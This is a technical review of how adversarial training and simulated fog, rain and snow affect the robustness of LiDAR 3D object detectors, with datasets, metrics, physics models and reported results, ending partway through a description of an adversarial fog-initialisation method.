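# Adversarial training and simulated augmentation for robust LiDAR 3D object detection: gains, costs and transfer to real adversaries

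## What does a LiDAR detector do, and what would make it robust?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A spinning LiDAR on the roof of a self-driving car sends out pulses in all directions and times their echoes to record the shape of the surroundings several times a second. A 3D object detector is the neural network that finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in that record and outputs a box around each one. The driving software then plans a path around the boxes.

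These detectors score well on clear-weather scans, which make up most of their training data. They do worse in fog and snow, on crashed or unfamiliar vehicles, and on scans deliberately altered to cause errors. There are two main remedies in training. Simulated augmentation alters training scans using a model of weather, damage or the sensor. Adversarial training uses an optimisation algorithm to alter the scans, within a limit, to increase the detector's error. Whether either remedy makes a detector robust depends a good deal on how robustness is defined.

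### From laser pulses to labelled boxes

Each pulse has a direction, given by an azimuth α and an inclination φ, and the delay of its echo gives a range r. Together these give a point in space (x = r cos φ cos α, y = r cos φ sin α, z = r sin φ), and the sensor also records the strength of the return. The set of these points is the point cloud. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues collected the *nuScenes* dataset (2019) by driving cars through Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam LiDAR. The sensor turns 20 times a second and measures up to 1.4 million points per second, or 70,000 per turn, with an accuracy of about 2 cm.

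LiDAR beams fan out at fixed angles, so points thin out quickly with distance. A labelled object in nuScenes can contain 12,000 points at 3 m but only about 100 at 80 m. Many of the distant cars that the *SECOND* detector missed had fewer than ten points (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018).

The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes each box with eight quantities: the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width, height and heading, and its class.

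Point clouds are hard for a neural network to process because the points have no particular order and most of the space is empty. SECOND, a voxel-based detector by Yan and colleagues, divides the space around the car into cells (voxels) 0.2 m wide, 0.2 m long and 0.4 m high, and summarises the points in each cell as a short list of numbers. Only about half a per cent of the cells contain any points, so the network applies its 3D filters only at occupied locations. It then flattens the result into a map seen from above and predicts boxes on that map.

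*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into squares 0.16 m wide but doesn't divide the space vertically, so each cell is a column. A small network condenses each column to 64 numbers. The columns then become the pixels of an image, and ordinary 2D image filters process this image to detect objects. This design makes it faster than SECOND, at 62 scans a second compared with 20.

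*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) detects objects directly from raw points, without a grid. It takes 16,384 points, classifies each as object or background, proposes a box from every object point and refines the better proposals in a second stage.

Any grid loses detail finer than its cells, as Mao and colleagues point out, and smaller cells use more memory. The grid also matters for attacks, because shifting a point by a few centimetres can move it into a neighbouring cell. SECOND and PointPillars both predict corrections to a template box of fixed size, which matters for unusual cars. SECOND's car template, an average over the training data, is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high.

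### Datasets and scores

That training data came from KITTI, a 2012 dataset from Karlsruhe, Germany. KITTI's benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans, all from daytime drives in good weather. The Waymo Open Dataset is much larger. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, from American cities and suburbs. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of the same length, with rain in 19.4% of the labelled frames and darkness in 11.6%.

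The fourth dataset, Seeing Through Fog, covers real bad weather. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 km through northern Europe in February and December. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain. The LiDAR's range fell from 100 m or more in clear air to 25 m where visibility was below 50 m. They judged that even this long drive produced too few bad-weather frames to train on, so they trained on clear data and kept the rest for testing. This scarcity is the main argument for simulating weather.

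To score a detector, KITTI counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together.

Suppose a car is 4.6 m long, and the detector outputs a box with the right size and heading but 1 m too far forward. The two boxes share 3.6 m of length and together cover 5.6 m. Width and height cancel, so the IoU is 3.6/5.6, or about 0.64. Under the 0.7 rule, the prediction counts as a false alarm and the car as a miss, even though the detector located the car to within 1 m. The largest lengthwise error that still passes is about 0.8 m. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.8 m long, the 0.5 rule allows an error of up to 27 cm.

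nuScenes uses a different test, the distance between the two centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The misplaced box above passes at 2 m and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because a small displacement can reduce the IoU of a pedestrian or a bicycle to zero. A recent account of the protocol, in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), adds that sparse LiDAR data often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent in any case. An attack or a snowfall that mostly displaces boxes will therefore look worse on KITTI than on nuScenes, and one should not compare raw scores across the two.

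Average precision (AP) summarises the matches for one class. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision. With p(r) for the precision at recall r, Mao and colleagues give

$$AP = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\, dr,$$

which is the area under the precision-recall curve after smoothing out its dips. The mean over classes is mAP, which on nuScenes is also a mean over the four distances. Higher is better, and papers usually print both as percentages. Clean accuracy means such a score on ordinary, unaltered scans. AP is a crude guide to safety: as Mao and colleagues note, it can penalise a missed car just ahead about as much as one far down the road.

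### Ordinary augmentation

Nearly every detector already trains on mildly altered scans. Yan and colleagues rotate each training scan by up to 45 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%, and Lang and colleagues also mirror it. Yan and colleagues also introduced object sampling, or ground-truth sampling. They extract the points of every labelled object in the training set and store them in a database. During training, they paste random objects into the current scan and remove any that collide with something already there.

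Object sampling helps because a single scan holds few objects to learn from. Lang and colleagues paste 15 cars and 8 cyclists into each scan, and credit the technique with about 3 points of mAP in the older detectors they re-implemented. For PointRCNN the gain was smaller, from 77.7 to 78.6 AP on cars of moderate difficulty. A more elaborate augmentation has to improve on a detector trained with object sampling, since one trained without it is easy to improve. But the pasted cars come from the same sensor and weather as the rest of the data, so object sampling can't add fog or wrecked cars to a dataset that has none.

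### Adversarial training

Training in general means adjusting a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that measures how far its output is from the labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, working with image classifiers. For a training set of n examples it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

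For a LiDAR detector, xᵢ is the i-th training scan, yᵢ is its list of true boxes, and δᵢ is a change to that scan. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and its size is the perturbation budget, for example 10 cm per point. For each scan, adversarial training looks for the allowed change that increases the detector's loss most, and it chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged over scans, as small as possible.

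Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random allowed change and, for a scan x with true boxes y, repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to move each coordinate of the input to raise the loss. The algorithm moves every coordinate a small step α in that direction. If the result lies outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back to the nearest allowed input. (The procedure increases the loss; "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) After some number of steps, the outer minimisation adjusts θ using the altered scan as an ordinary training example. A single step without the random start is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

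Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each PGD iteration needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) used 40 iterations to attack detectors but only one to generate training examples.

The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee, though only for changes in S. If the loss is small for every such change, none of them can fool the model. In practice, PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, so it may miss a worse input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for small images, but it applies less surely to point clouds, where a moving point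 can jump between grid cells.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count successes

PGD needs the detector's parameters to compute gradients. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker must either learn from the detector's outputs or use a transfer attack, which is computed on another model in the hope that it also works on the detector. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks.

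Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found an even wider gap between white-box and black-box attacks. On nuScenes, a white-box attack that shifted points cut the car AP of CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, by 65.5%, while a black-box attack did not lower it. They conclude that detectors resist black-box attacks well, but they tried only one, so the result may equally mean that this attack was weak.

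A common measure of damage is the mAP ratio, which Zhang and colleagues use. It is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean scans. The ratio allows comparison between detectors of different quality, but it can make a poor detector look more robust than a better one. A detector that falls from 80 to 40 mAP has a ratio of 50%, while one that falls from 50 to 30 has a ratio of 60%, even though its mAP under attack is lower.

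Attack success rate is the share of targeted objects for which the attack produces the intended error, such as a missed car. Chandorkar and colleagues object that the usual count includes objects the detector had already missed on the clean scan. They exclude these and count an attack as successful when the detector misclassifies the object or its confidence drops below 0.15. The objection is sound, though on Waymo their definition changed the rate by at most two percentage points. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.20 changed it by up to seven points.

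### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers call a detector robust if it tolerates natural changes, tolerates worst-case digital changes within a set limit, or resists a physical adversary. A detector that is robust in one sense may not be robust in the others.

Natural changes include fog, snow, a crumpled bonnet and another country's cars. They can be very large, but nobody selects them to defeat the detector, so the appropriate test is average performance on a representative sample. A detector with a high average in fog can still fail completely on a particular scan that differs from a clean one by 5 cm per point. Similarly, a guarantee for shifts of up to 10 cm does not cover a fog bank that removes every return beyond 25 m.

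Zhang and colleagues argue that their digital attacks are plausible even without an attacker, because real sensors make range errors and lose points. But nothing in the sensor aligns these errors with the gradient of the loss, so testing a detector with random 2 cm errors is different from testing it with 2 cm errors chosen by an attack. Zhang and colleagues themselves evaluate snow, missing beams and random jitter separately from their attacks.

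A physical adversary places an object on the road or on a car roof, or aims a laser at the sensor so that it records false points or loses true ones (spoofing). This adversary is weaker than the digital one in an important way, because altering the scene cannot shift each of 70,000 points independently. But it is not bound by the digital limit on how far points can move. A board on a roof creates returns where there was only air, perhaps a metre from the nearest original point, so it falls outside any set S that limits each point's movement to 10 cm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of rooftop objects to a lack of relevant training data, which augmentation could supply. If they are right, training with such objects may fix this weakness but leave the detector as vulnerable to PGD as before.

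## How is bad weather simulated, and does training on it help in real fog and snow?

Fog, rain and snow degrade a LiDAR scan in two ways. Droplets and flakes absorb or deflect part of every pulse, so the echo from an object comes back weaker (attenuation). They also reflect some light back to the sensor (backscatter), which may record a point in mid-air. Because labelled bad-weather scans are scarce, researchers calculate both effects and apply them to clear scans. The objects do not move, so the original bounding boxes remain valid.

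### The fog model, step by step

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model the echo of a single pulse. Because arrival time gives distance, they treat the received power as a function of range R:

$$P(R) = \frac{2C_A}{c} \int_0^{R} H(R-s)\, P_T\!\left(\frac{2s}{c}\right) ds.$$

Here P_T is the power of the outgoing pulse at a given time, c is the speed of light, 2s/c is the time light needs to travel a distance s and back, and C_A is a sensor constant. H is the impulse response, the light that the surroundings would return from each distance if the pulse were infinitely short. A real pulse has some length, so the integral blurs H. With the assumed pulse width of 20 nanoseconds, the echo of a flat wall spreads across 6 m of the range axis. The sensor still reports a single distance, usually that of the strongest echo.

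In fog, with a solid object at distance R₀, the impulse response is

$$H(R) = \frac{e^{-2\alpha R}\,\xi(R)}{R^2}\Big(\beta_0\,\delta(R-R_0) + \beta\,U(R_0-R)\Big).$$

The fraction describes how the light weakens on its way out and back. Light fades exponentially in fog at a rate α per metre, and the 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. The light also spreads out, which gives the R². The factor ξ(R) allows for the first metre or two in front of the sensor, where the receiver's field of view does not yet cover the whole beam. The bracket describes what reflects the light. Its first term is a spike at R₀, the hard return from the object, whose reflectivity is β₀. The second is the soft return from the fog, which has strength β and is spread over every distance between sensor and object (U equals 1 there and 0 beyond). In clear weather α and β are both zero.

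Since the integral is linear, one can work out the two returns separately. The hard return is simply a weakened copy of the original echo:

$$P^{\text{hard}}_{\text{fog}}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0}\, P_{\text{clear}}(R).$$

The clear scan already contains the strength of the original echo, so the simulation can compute this part without knowing the object's paint or angle. At α = 0.06 per metre, visibility is about 3/α, or 50 m. An object 30 m away then keeps e^(−2 × 0.06 × 30) = e^−3.6, or about 2.7%, of its return power. At 10 m it would keep about 30%, and at 50 m about 0.25%.

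The soft return has no closed-form solution, so Hahner and colleagues compute it numerically every 10 cm along the ray and take the highest value. If the hard return is stronger, the point stays in place with reduced strength. If the soft return is stronger, the algorithm moves the point along its ray to the distance where the fog's echo peaks. It then multiplies that distance by a random factor between one half and two, because otherwise all the fog points would lie on a circle around the car.

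This rule explains why distant objects in recorded fog lose their points to the fog while nearby ones keep them. The fog's echo comes mostly from the air close to the sensor and hardly depends on what stands behind it, while an object's echo shrinks quickly with distance. In one recorded scene, with a hill on the left of the road and open land on the right, the stray points form a half circle on the right only. The simulation produces a similar half circle when applied to a clear-weather scan of a similar scene. The earlier fog model of Bijelic and colleagues, fitted to measurements in a 30 m fog chamber, does not reproduce this pattern.

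The algorithm also returns exactly one point for each point it receives, so it never deletes points, although real fog does. It adds no fog point for a pulse that met only sky in the clear scan, although real fog might well produce one.

### Rain and snow

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, cover rain, snow and fog in one model. They derive the attenuation from the droplets:

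$$\alpha = \int_0^\infty \sigma_{\text{ext}}(D)\, N(D)\, dD.$$

N(D) is the density of droplets of diameter D. For rain, this density is calculated from the rain rate. The cross-section σ_ext(D) is the area of the beam from which one such droplet removes light, and it is calculated with Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattered by a sphere.

A single large drop near the sensor can return more light than a car, so LISA simulates large drops individually instead of averaging their effect. It places drops wider than 50 micrometres at random in each beam and compares the strongest drop's echo with the object's. If the drop's echo is stronger, LISA moves the point to the drop.

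LISA also deletes points too weak for the sensor to detect and adds range noise that grows as the signal weakens. It calculates the detection limit from the maximum range on the sensor's data sheet. Under this rule, a sensor with a 120 m range can detect an object that reflects 30% of the light up to 69 m away in clear air, but only up to about 29 m away in fog with α = 0.029. LISA leaves out the random drops when simulating fog because fog droplets are tiny. Its fog therefore weakens, blurs and deletes points but creates no false ones, which is nearly the opposite of the simplification in Hahner and colleagues' fog model.

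Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) simulate individual snowflakes in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*. For each of the sensor's laser lines, they scatter spherical flakes around the car, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate, and calculate what share of the beam each flake blocks. They assume the beam widens by 3 mm per metre, so a 5 mm flake blocks most of it at 2 m, where it is 6 mm wide, but about a twentieth at 30 m, where it is 9 cm wide. Each flake returns an echo in proportion to the share it blocks, the echoes add up, and the highest peak becomes the recorded point. A beam that misses every flake keeps its point unchanged, whereas LISA weakens all points according to their distance.

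The simulation also models wet ground. In Seeing Through Fog, wet roads accompany the snowfall and are the main reason that road points disappear. The film of water reflects the pulse forward like a mirror, away from the sensor. The simulation covers the road with 0.1 to 1.2 mm of water, calculates the weaker echo using the standard equations for reflection and refraction, and deletes points whose echo falls below the sensor's noise level.

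### Results on recorded fog

For the fog experiment, Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors from scratch on the 3,469 clear training scans of Seeing Through Fog. For each scan, they drew α from six values from 0 to 0.06, so about one scan in six stayed clear. The detectors include PV-RCNN, which combines a voxel grid with raw points, and Part-A², which also estimates which part of an object each point belongs to. The test sets contained 786 scans recorded in dense fog, 946 in light fog and 1,847 in clear weather. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is more lenient than KITTI's usual 0.7.

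| Detector | Dense fog, clear training | Dense fog, model of Bijelic and colleagues | Dense fog, model of Hahner and colleagues | Change on clear scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 | −0.3 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | +0.1 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | +0.8 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 | +0.1 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 | −0.1 |

Fog training improved all five detectors in dense fog, by 1.0 to 4.6 points, with almost no loss in clear weather. In light fog, three improved and two got slightly worse. The dense-fog gains are small compared with the drop from clear weather. PV-RCNN with clear training scores 77.1 on clear scans and 31 points lower in dense fog, and fog training recovers 1.4 of those points. Across the five detectors, it recovers between 3% and 13% of the difference, which partly reflects different scenes because the clear and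 foggy scans come from different drives. The results table doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs, so the one-point gains should be treated with some caution.

The cruder fog model of Bijelic and colleagues produces about 70% of the average gain. Accurate physics helps, but most of the benefit seems to come from training the detector on some kind of simulated fog.

Results for pedestrians are less consistent, with AP rising by 5.1 points for PointRCNN and falling by 1.3 for PV-RCNN. The dense-fog test set contains only 28 cyclists, too few to draw conclusions about that class.

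Hahner and colleagues also tried removing fog noise from the scans given to detectors trained on clear weather. Their sensor can record both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse, so they kept only points that appeared in both, which removes much of the noise. Car AP rose by at most 0.6. Stray points in the air are apparently a minor problem, and the larger one must be missing echoes from the cars. Kilic and colleagues drew the same conclusion from simulated rain, where missing points caused most of the missed detections.

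### Results on recorded snow and rain

The snow experiment used the same clear training scans as the fog experiment but added much less simulated weather. Hahner and colleagues altered only every tenth scan, adding snowfall of up to 2.5 mm per hour. They tested seven detectors on 1,404 scans with heavy snowfall, 2,512 with light snowfall and 1,816 clear ones, and averaged the results over three training runs. The scores are again AP for cars of moderate difficulty, but they use KITTI's standard thresholds, so they are not comparable with the more lenient fog scores. Voxel R-CNN is a two-stage voxel detector.

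| Detector | Heavy snow, clear training | Heavy snow, simulated snow and wet ground | Change in light snow | Change on clear scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.7 | 41.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 39.5 | 40.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | 38.7 | 40.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Part-A² | 36.6 | 37.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| PointRCNN | 36.7 | 37.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| SECOND | 36.1 | 37.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
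| PointPillars | 30.9 | 31.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on simulated weather improves detection in heavy snow by about 1.2 points on average and 2.1 at best. Snow does less harm than dense fog in this dataset. Detectors trained on clear scans score 5 to 7 points lower in heavy snowfall than in clear weather, and simulation recovers 7% to 37% of that loss. In light snow, the gains are close to zero.

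Simulating wet ground added little. With simulated snowfall alone, the average gain in heavy snow was slightly larger, at 1.4 points, and four of the seven detectors did better without the wet-ground model. Hahner and colleagues write that snowfall simulation alone also consistently improves clear-weather performance, but their table shows small losses for Voxel R-CNN and PointRCNN.

Robustness to one kind of weather did not carry over to another. When Hahner and colleagues trained the detectors on simulated fog and tested them in heavy snowfall, four got worse, one stayed the same and two improved by at most 0.6 points. Training on LISA's simulated snow improved only Part-A², though Hahner and colleagues chose the settings themselves and LISA's designers might have tuned it differently. Filtering out snow returns before detection also lowered every detector's score in heavy snow, because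 the filter deleted valid returns too. On clear scans, it lowered scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points.

The evidence for rain comes from Kilic and colleagues, who retrained three detectors on Waymo scans with simulated rain and tested them on Waymo scenes recorded in real rain. With rain simulated by LISA, vehicle mAP rose from 40.0 to 45.7 for SECOND, from 48.5 to 50.8 for Part-A² and from 42.2 to 45.0 for PV-RCNN. These are the largest gains of the three original simulation papers, but Kilic and colleagues do not give clear-weather scores after retraining, so any loss of accuracy in clear weather is unknown.

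Training on rain simulated with an older model by Goodin and colleagues, which removes far too many lidar points, lowered Part-A²'s score by 14 points but raised PV-RCNN's by 4.5, more than LISA did. A simulator's realism is evidently a poor guide to how much a particular detector will gain from it.

### Why simulated tests are a different matter

A simulator can also alter the test scans, which takes little effort and gives full control over severity. Two common corruption benchmarks, one by Dong and colleagues (2023) and the other called Robo3D (2023), do this by applying simulated weather and sensor faults to existing datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes. Their scores measure how well detectors handle simulated conditions, which may differ from how well they handle real weather.

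Kilic and colleagues took detectors trained on clear-weather Waymo scans and tested them on real rain and on three simulations of it. Their results give some idea of how much simulated and real rain can differ.

| Test scans (vehicle mAP) | SECOND | Part-A² | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 58.4 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Recorded rain | 40.0 | 48.5 | 42.2 |
| Fog model of Bijelic and colleagues, adapted to rain | 50.8 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
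| LISA | 28.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Rain model of Goodin and colleagues | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

Results in recorded rain fall between those of the simulations, and LISA overstates the drop in detection performance by 7 to 17 points. Some of the mismatch may come from the choice of rain rates, or from the rainy recordings showing different scenes. But the best detector also differs, with PV-RCNN leading under LISA and Part-A² leading in real rain. A ranking from a simulated benchmark may therefore not hold in real weather.

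Evaluation can also be circular when the same simulator generates the training and test data, because the detector has already trained on that simulator's particular errors. Gains measured this way are weak evidence of better performance in real weather, so the rest of this section gives them little weight.

### What the simulators leave out

The fog model uses the same α and β everywhere, so its simulated fog is uniform. Real fog is patchy, and one car may be clearly visible while another at the same distance is not. Training on the simulated fog doesn't expose a detector to this variation.

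The simulated fog also depends on an assumption about its droplets. Hahner and colleagues set the backscatter β from visibility alone, as 0.046 divided by the visibility in metres. In *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*, Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead calculated it from droplet sizes using Mie theory. This raised β about 18-fold for strong fog, from 0.0011 to 0.020, and about 23-fold for moderate fog, but hardly changed the attenuation. Because the fog's echo is proportional to β, the rule that moves points would turn many more of them into fog returns.

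In this comparison, Shinde and colleagues used a visibility of 40 m for the simple formula, but their attenuation of 0.029 per metre implies about 100 m by the 3/α rule. The disagreement would be even larger if the visibilities matched.

The choice of size distribution also affects the attenuation. For moderate fog, Shinde and colleagues obtained α = 0.019 with one distribution from the literature and 0.026 with another. An object at 30 m keeps 33% of its return power with the first and 21% with the second. They report detection accuracy of around 99% for cars and 73% for pedestrians after training on altered KITTI scans. KITTI contains no recorded fog, so we cannot tell from these figures which distribution is more realistic.

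The fog model and LISA don't include wet roads, and the snow model includes wet roads but not spray. Spray matters on fast roads, where a vehicle's wheels raise a cloud that follows it. Researchers have simulated spray separately, but none of the experiments above trained on it. In one recorded highway scene with whirled-up snow dust, PV-RCNN found the vehicle ahead only after training on simulated snow. This is encouraging, but it is a single scene selected for the paper.

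LISA takes its main sensor settings from data sheets, but the separate fog and snow models also need details that manufacturers do not publish. Hahner and colleagues assumed a pulse width of 20 nanoseconds in the fog paper and 10 in the snow paper, for the same dataset. They chose the reflectivity β₀ by trial, so that the simulated return strengths resembled those in recorded fog, and then stretched the strengths to fill the sensor's scale because its internal gain is unknown. A simulator tuned to one LiDAR may therefore need new tuning for another. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) left snowfall simulators out of their experiments in *How Hard is Snow?* because the existing ones did not directly fit their sensor and would have needed careful tuning to give meaningful results.

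### Snow on the cars

The most surprising omission from these simulations is snow that has already landed. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) labelled 30,104 cars in scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowfall is unusually heavy, and tested five detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI scans. All five scored higher in heavier snowfall, measured by the number of airborne snow points in each scan. The trend also appeared in CADC, a Canadian winter dataset with 7,000 labelled scans, after they retrained the detectors for its sensor.

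Falling snow still reduced accuracy in the Michigan data, where removing the snow points raised AP by 6.7% on average, but removing them made almost no difference in CADC. The upward trend remained after this cleaning, probably because the number of points on each car rose with snowfall in both datasets (the correlations were 0.82 and 0.73). Distance to the cars showed no significant trend in the Michigan data. Yang and Bos suggest that a layer of snow makes a car larger and less shiny. Clean paint reflects a slanting pulse away like a mirror, whereas snow scatters some of it back to the sensor. Their separate measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles support this.

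In Seeing Through Fog, by contrast, detectors did worse in heavy snowfall than in light. The two findings need not conflict, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, snowfall in that dataset is lighter than in CADC or the Michigan data, and perhaps less of it had settled on the cars. Yang and Bos compared snowy scans only with other snowy scans, so their result doesn't show that detection is better in snow than in clear weather. But it does mean that simulators that add only airborne snow train the detector on an incomplete version of winter, in which cars are harder to detect than they really are. It is unknown whether pedestrians also become easier to detect.

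To measure fairly how much snow harms detection, we would need the same scene with and without it. Tang and colleagues came fairly close by matching a clear sequence to each of CADC's 74 snowy ones, usually on the same road. The clear sequences came from more than 400 drives they had recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, in the same winters and with the same vehicle as CADC. The two drives in some pairs are a day apart. From first tests, they concluded that snow acts partly as noise and partly as a separate domain that a detector has to learn. A good next experiment would be to add simulated snow to the clear half and test on the snowy half.

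### Learned generators and results in 2026

Weather can be simulated by modelling its physics or by training a neural network to imitate recordings. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the two. They use LISA's method to move and delete points, and a generative network to correct the return strengths, which in their view physical models get wrong. The network learns from 5,000 simulated and 5,000 recorded scans for each kind of weather, with CADC as the source for snow. The scans don't need to be paired. A second network learns to distinguish generated strengths from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce strengths that the second network misclassifies as recorded. An added penalty keeps the output close to a physical formula for attenuation.

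Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) report the detection results in a companion paper, *ReaLiTy and LADS*, which builds on the same generator. They trained PV-RCNN on several mixtures of 4,000 scans each and tested it on recorded snow from CADC.

| Training scans | Car AP on recorded snow (IoU 0.7) |
|---|---|
| Clear KITTI | 6.8 |
| KITTI with generated snow | 28.4 |
| Half clear KITTI, half recorded snow | 32.6 |
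| Half KITTI with generated snow, half recorded snow | 39.5 |
| Recorded snow only | 47.9 |

The gain of almost 22 points from generated snow is far larger than any in the earlier experiments, but most of it probably has little to do with snow. KITTI and CADC were recorded in different countries, with different LiDARs and mountings, and Yang and Bos found that the labelled cars in CADC are larger than those in KITTI. When Hahner and colleagues trained and tested with the same sensor, heavy snowfall lowered detection scores by only 5 to 7 points. The baseline of 6.8 therefore seems to be due to the unfamiliar sensor and cars as much as to bad weather. The generator has probably also learned CADC's typical return strengths, so it would make KITTI scans more similar to the test data even if it added no snow.

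The obvious control is KITTI scans converted to CADC's sensor without added snow. Anand and colleagues have a module for converting between sensors, but they did not include this control in their detection experiment.

The comparison between the two half-and-half mixtures is more convincing, because both contain 2,000 recorded snow scans and so train the detector on data from the target sensor. Generated snow adds 6.9 points in this comparison and 7.6 in a repeat that uses nuScenes in place of KITTI. Recorded snow alone still beats every mixture by at least 8 points. If a developer can label a few thousand scans from the target sensor in the target weather, that is clearly a better use of effort, and simulation is useful mainly as a supplement.

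Research on camera images points the same way. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added fog to 270,000 Waymo images and trained image detectors on them. Training on a mixture of fog densities with 75% of the images worked as well as training on a single density with all of them, which supports varying α during training. They then retrained these detectors on real fog. At the usual learning rate, the detectors ended up worse than ones trained on real fog alone. A rate ten times higher removed this harm, but the gain was at most 1.2 points of mAP. These numbers may not carry over to LiDAR. The LiDAR half of their simulator still uses the 2021 model of Hahner and colleagues, and Mohamed and Huang note that there is no established standard for LiDAR fog.

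Better training may soon stop improving detection in dense fog. A LiDAR receives a continuous signal and normally keeps only its peaks as points. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset of complete signals, this step discards most of the echoes from objects in dense fog. A detector that works on point clouds cannot recover them, whatever data it was trained on. One response is to search the complete signal for the lost echoes. Another is to add radar, which is less affected by weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) justifies adding radar by arguing that robustness often stays limited once the LiDAR geometry is badly corrupted. The real recordings in *Fog-FWL* so far come only from artificial fog, and its detection results have not yet been published.

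## Can adversarial training replace weather simulation?

A fog simulator needs a model of fog and details of the sensor, and training on its output did little for detection in snow. Adversarial training needs neither, because it computes its alterations from the detector's own gradients. In principle, one procedure could prepare a detector for every kind of weather. Batten and Lomuscio (2025), in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*, tried this with PointRCNN. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning test data that differ in kind from the training data.)

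Earlier work on photographs gave little reason to expect that adversarial training could replace weather simulation. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) describe how adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to noise and blur but less accurate in simulated fog. They think such training makes a classifier rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog changes. They also trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% after ordinary training.

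Fog moves and removes points in a LiDAR scan instead of lowering contrast, so the explanation may not apply to LiDAR. Still, robustness to small changes evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to fog.

### How the method alters a scan

Batten and Lomuscio alter each training scan in two steps. They begin with a cheap initialisation that imitates the ring of false points that fog creates around the sensor. Each point has a return strength I and a position p, measured from the sensor, and receives the score

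$$S(p) = \frac{I}{e^{\lVert p \rVert}},$$

where ‖p‖ is its distance. The algorithm selects the n points with the lowest scores. Batten and Lomuscio do not state n, but they describe it as a small fraction of the scan.

The score is meant to pick out weak returns, but it depends almost entirely on distance. If distances are in metres, the strongest possible return (255 on this sensor's scale) at 30 m scores lower than a return of strength 1 at 24 m. The selected points therefore come mostly from the far edge of the scan.

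The algorithm then moves each selected point along its ray to

$$p' = R'\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

R′ is the distance at which the receiver's field of view first covers the whole laser beam. In practice, this distance is less than 2 m. Random noise in R′ spreads the ring slightly, and each moved point takes the average return strength of the scan.

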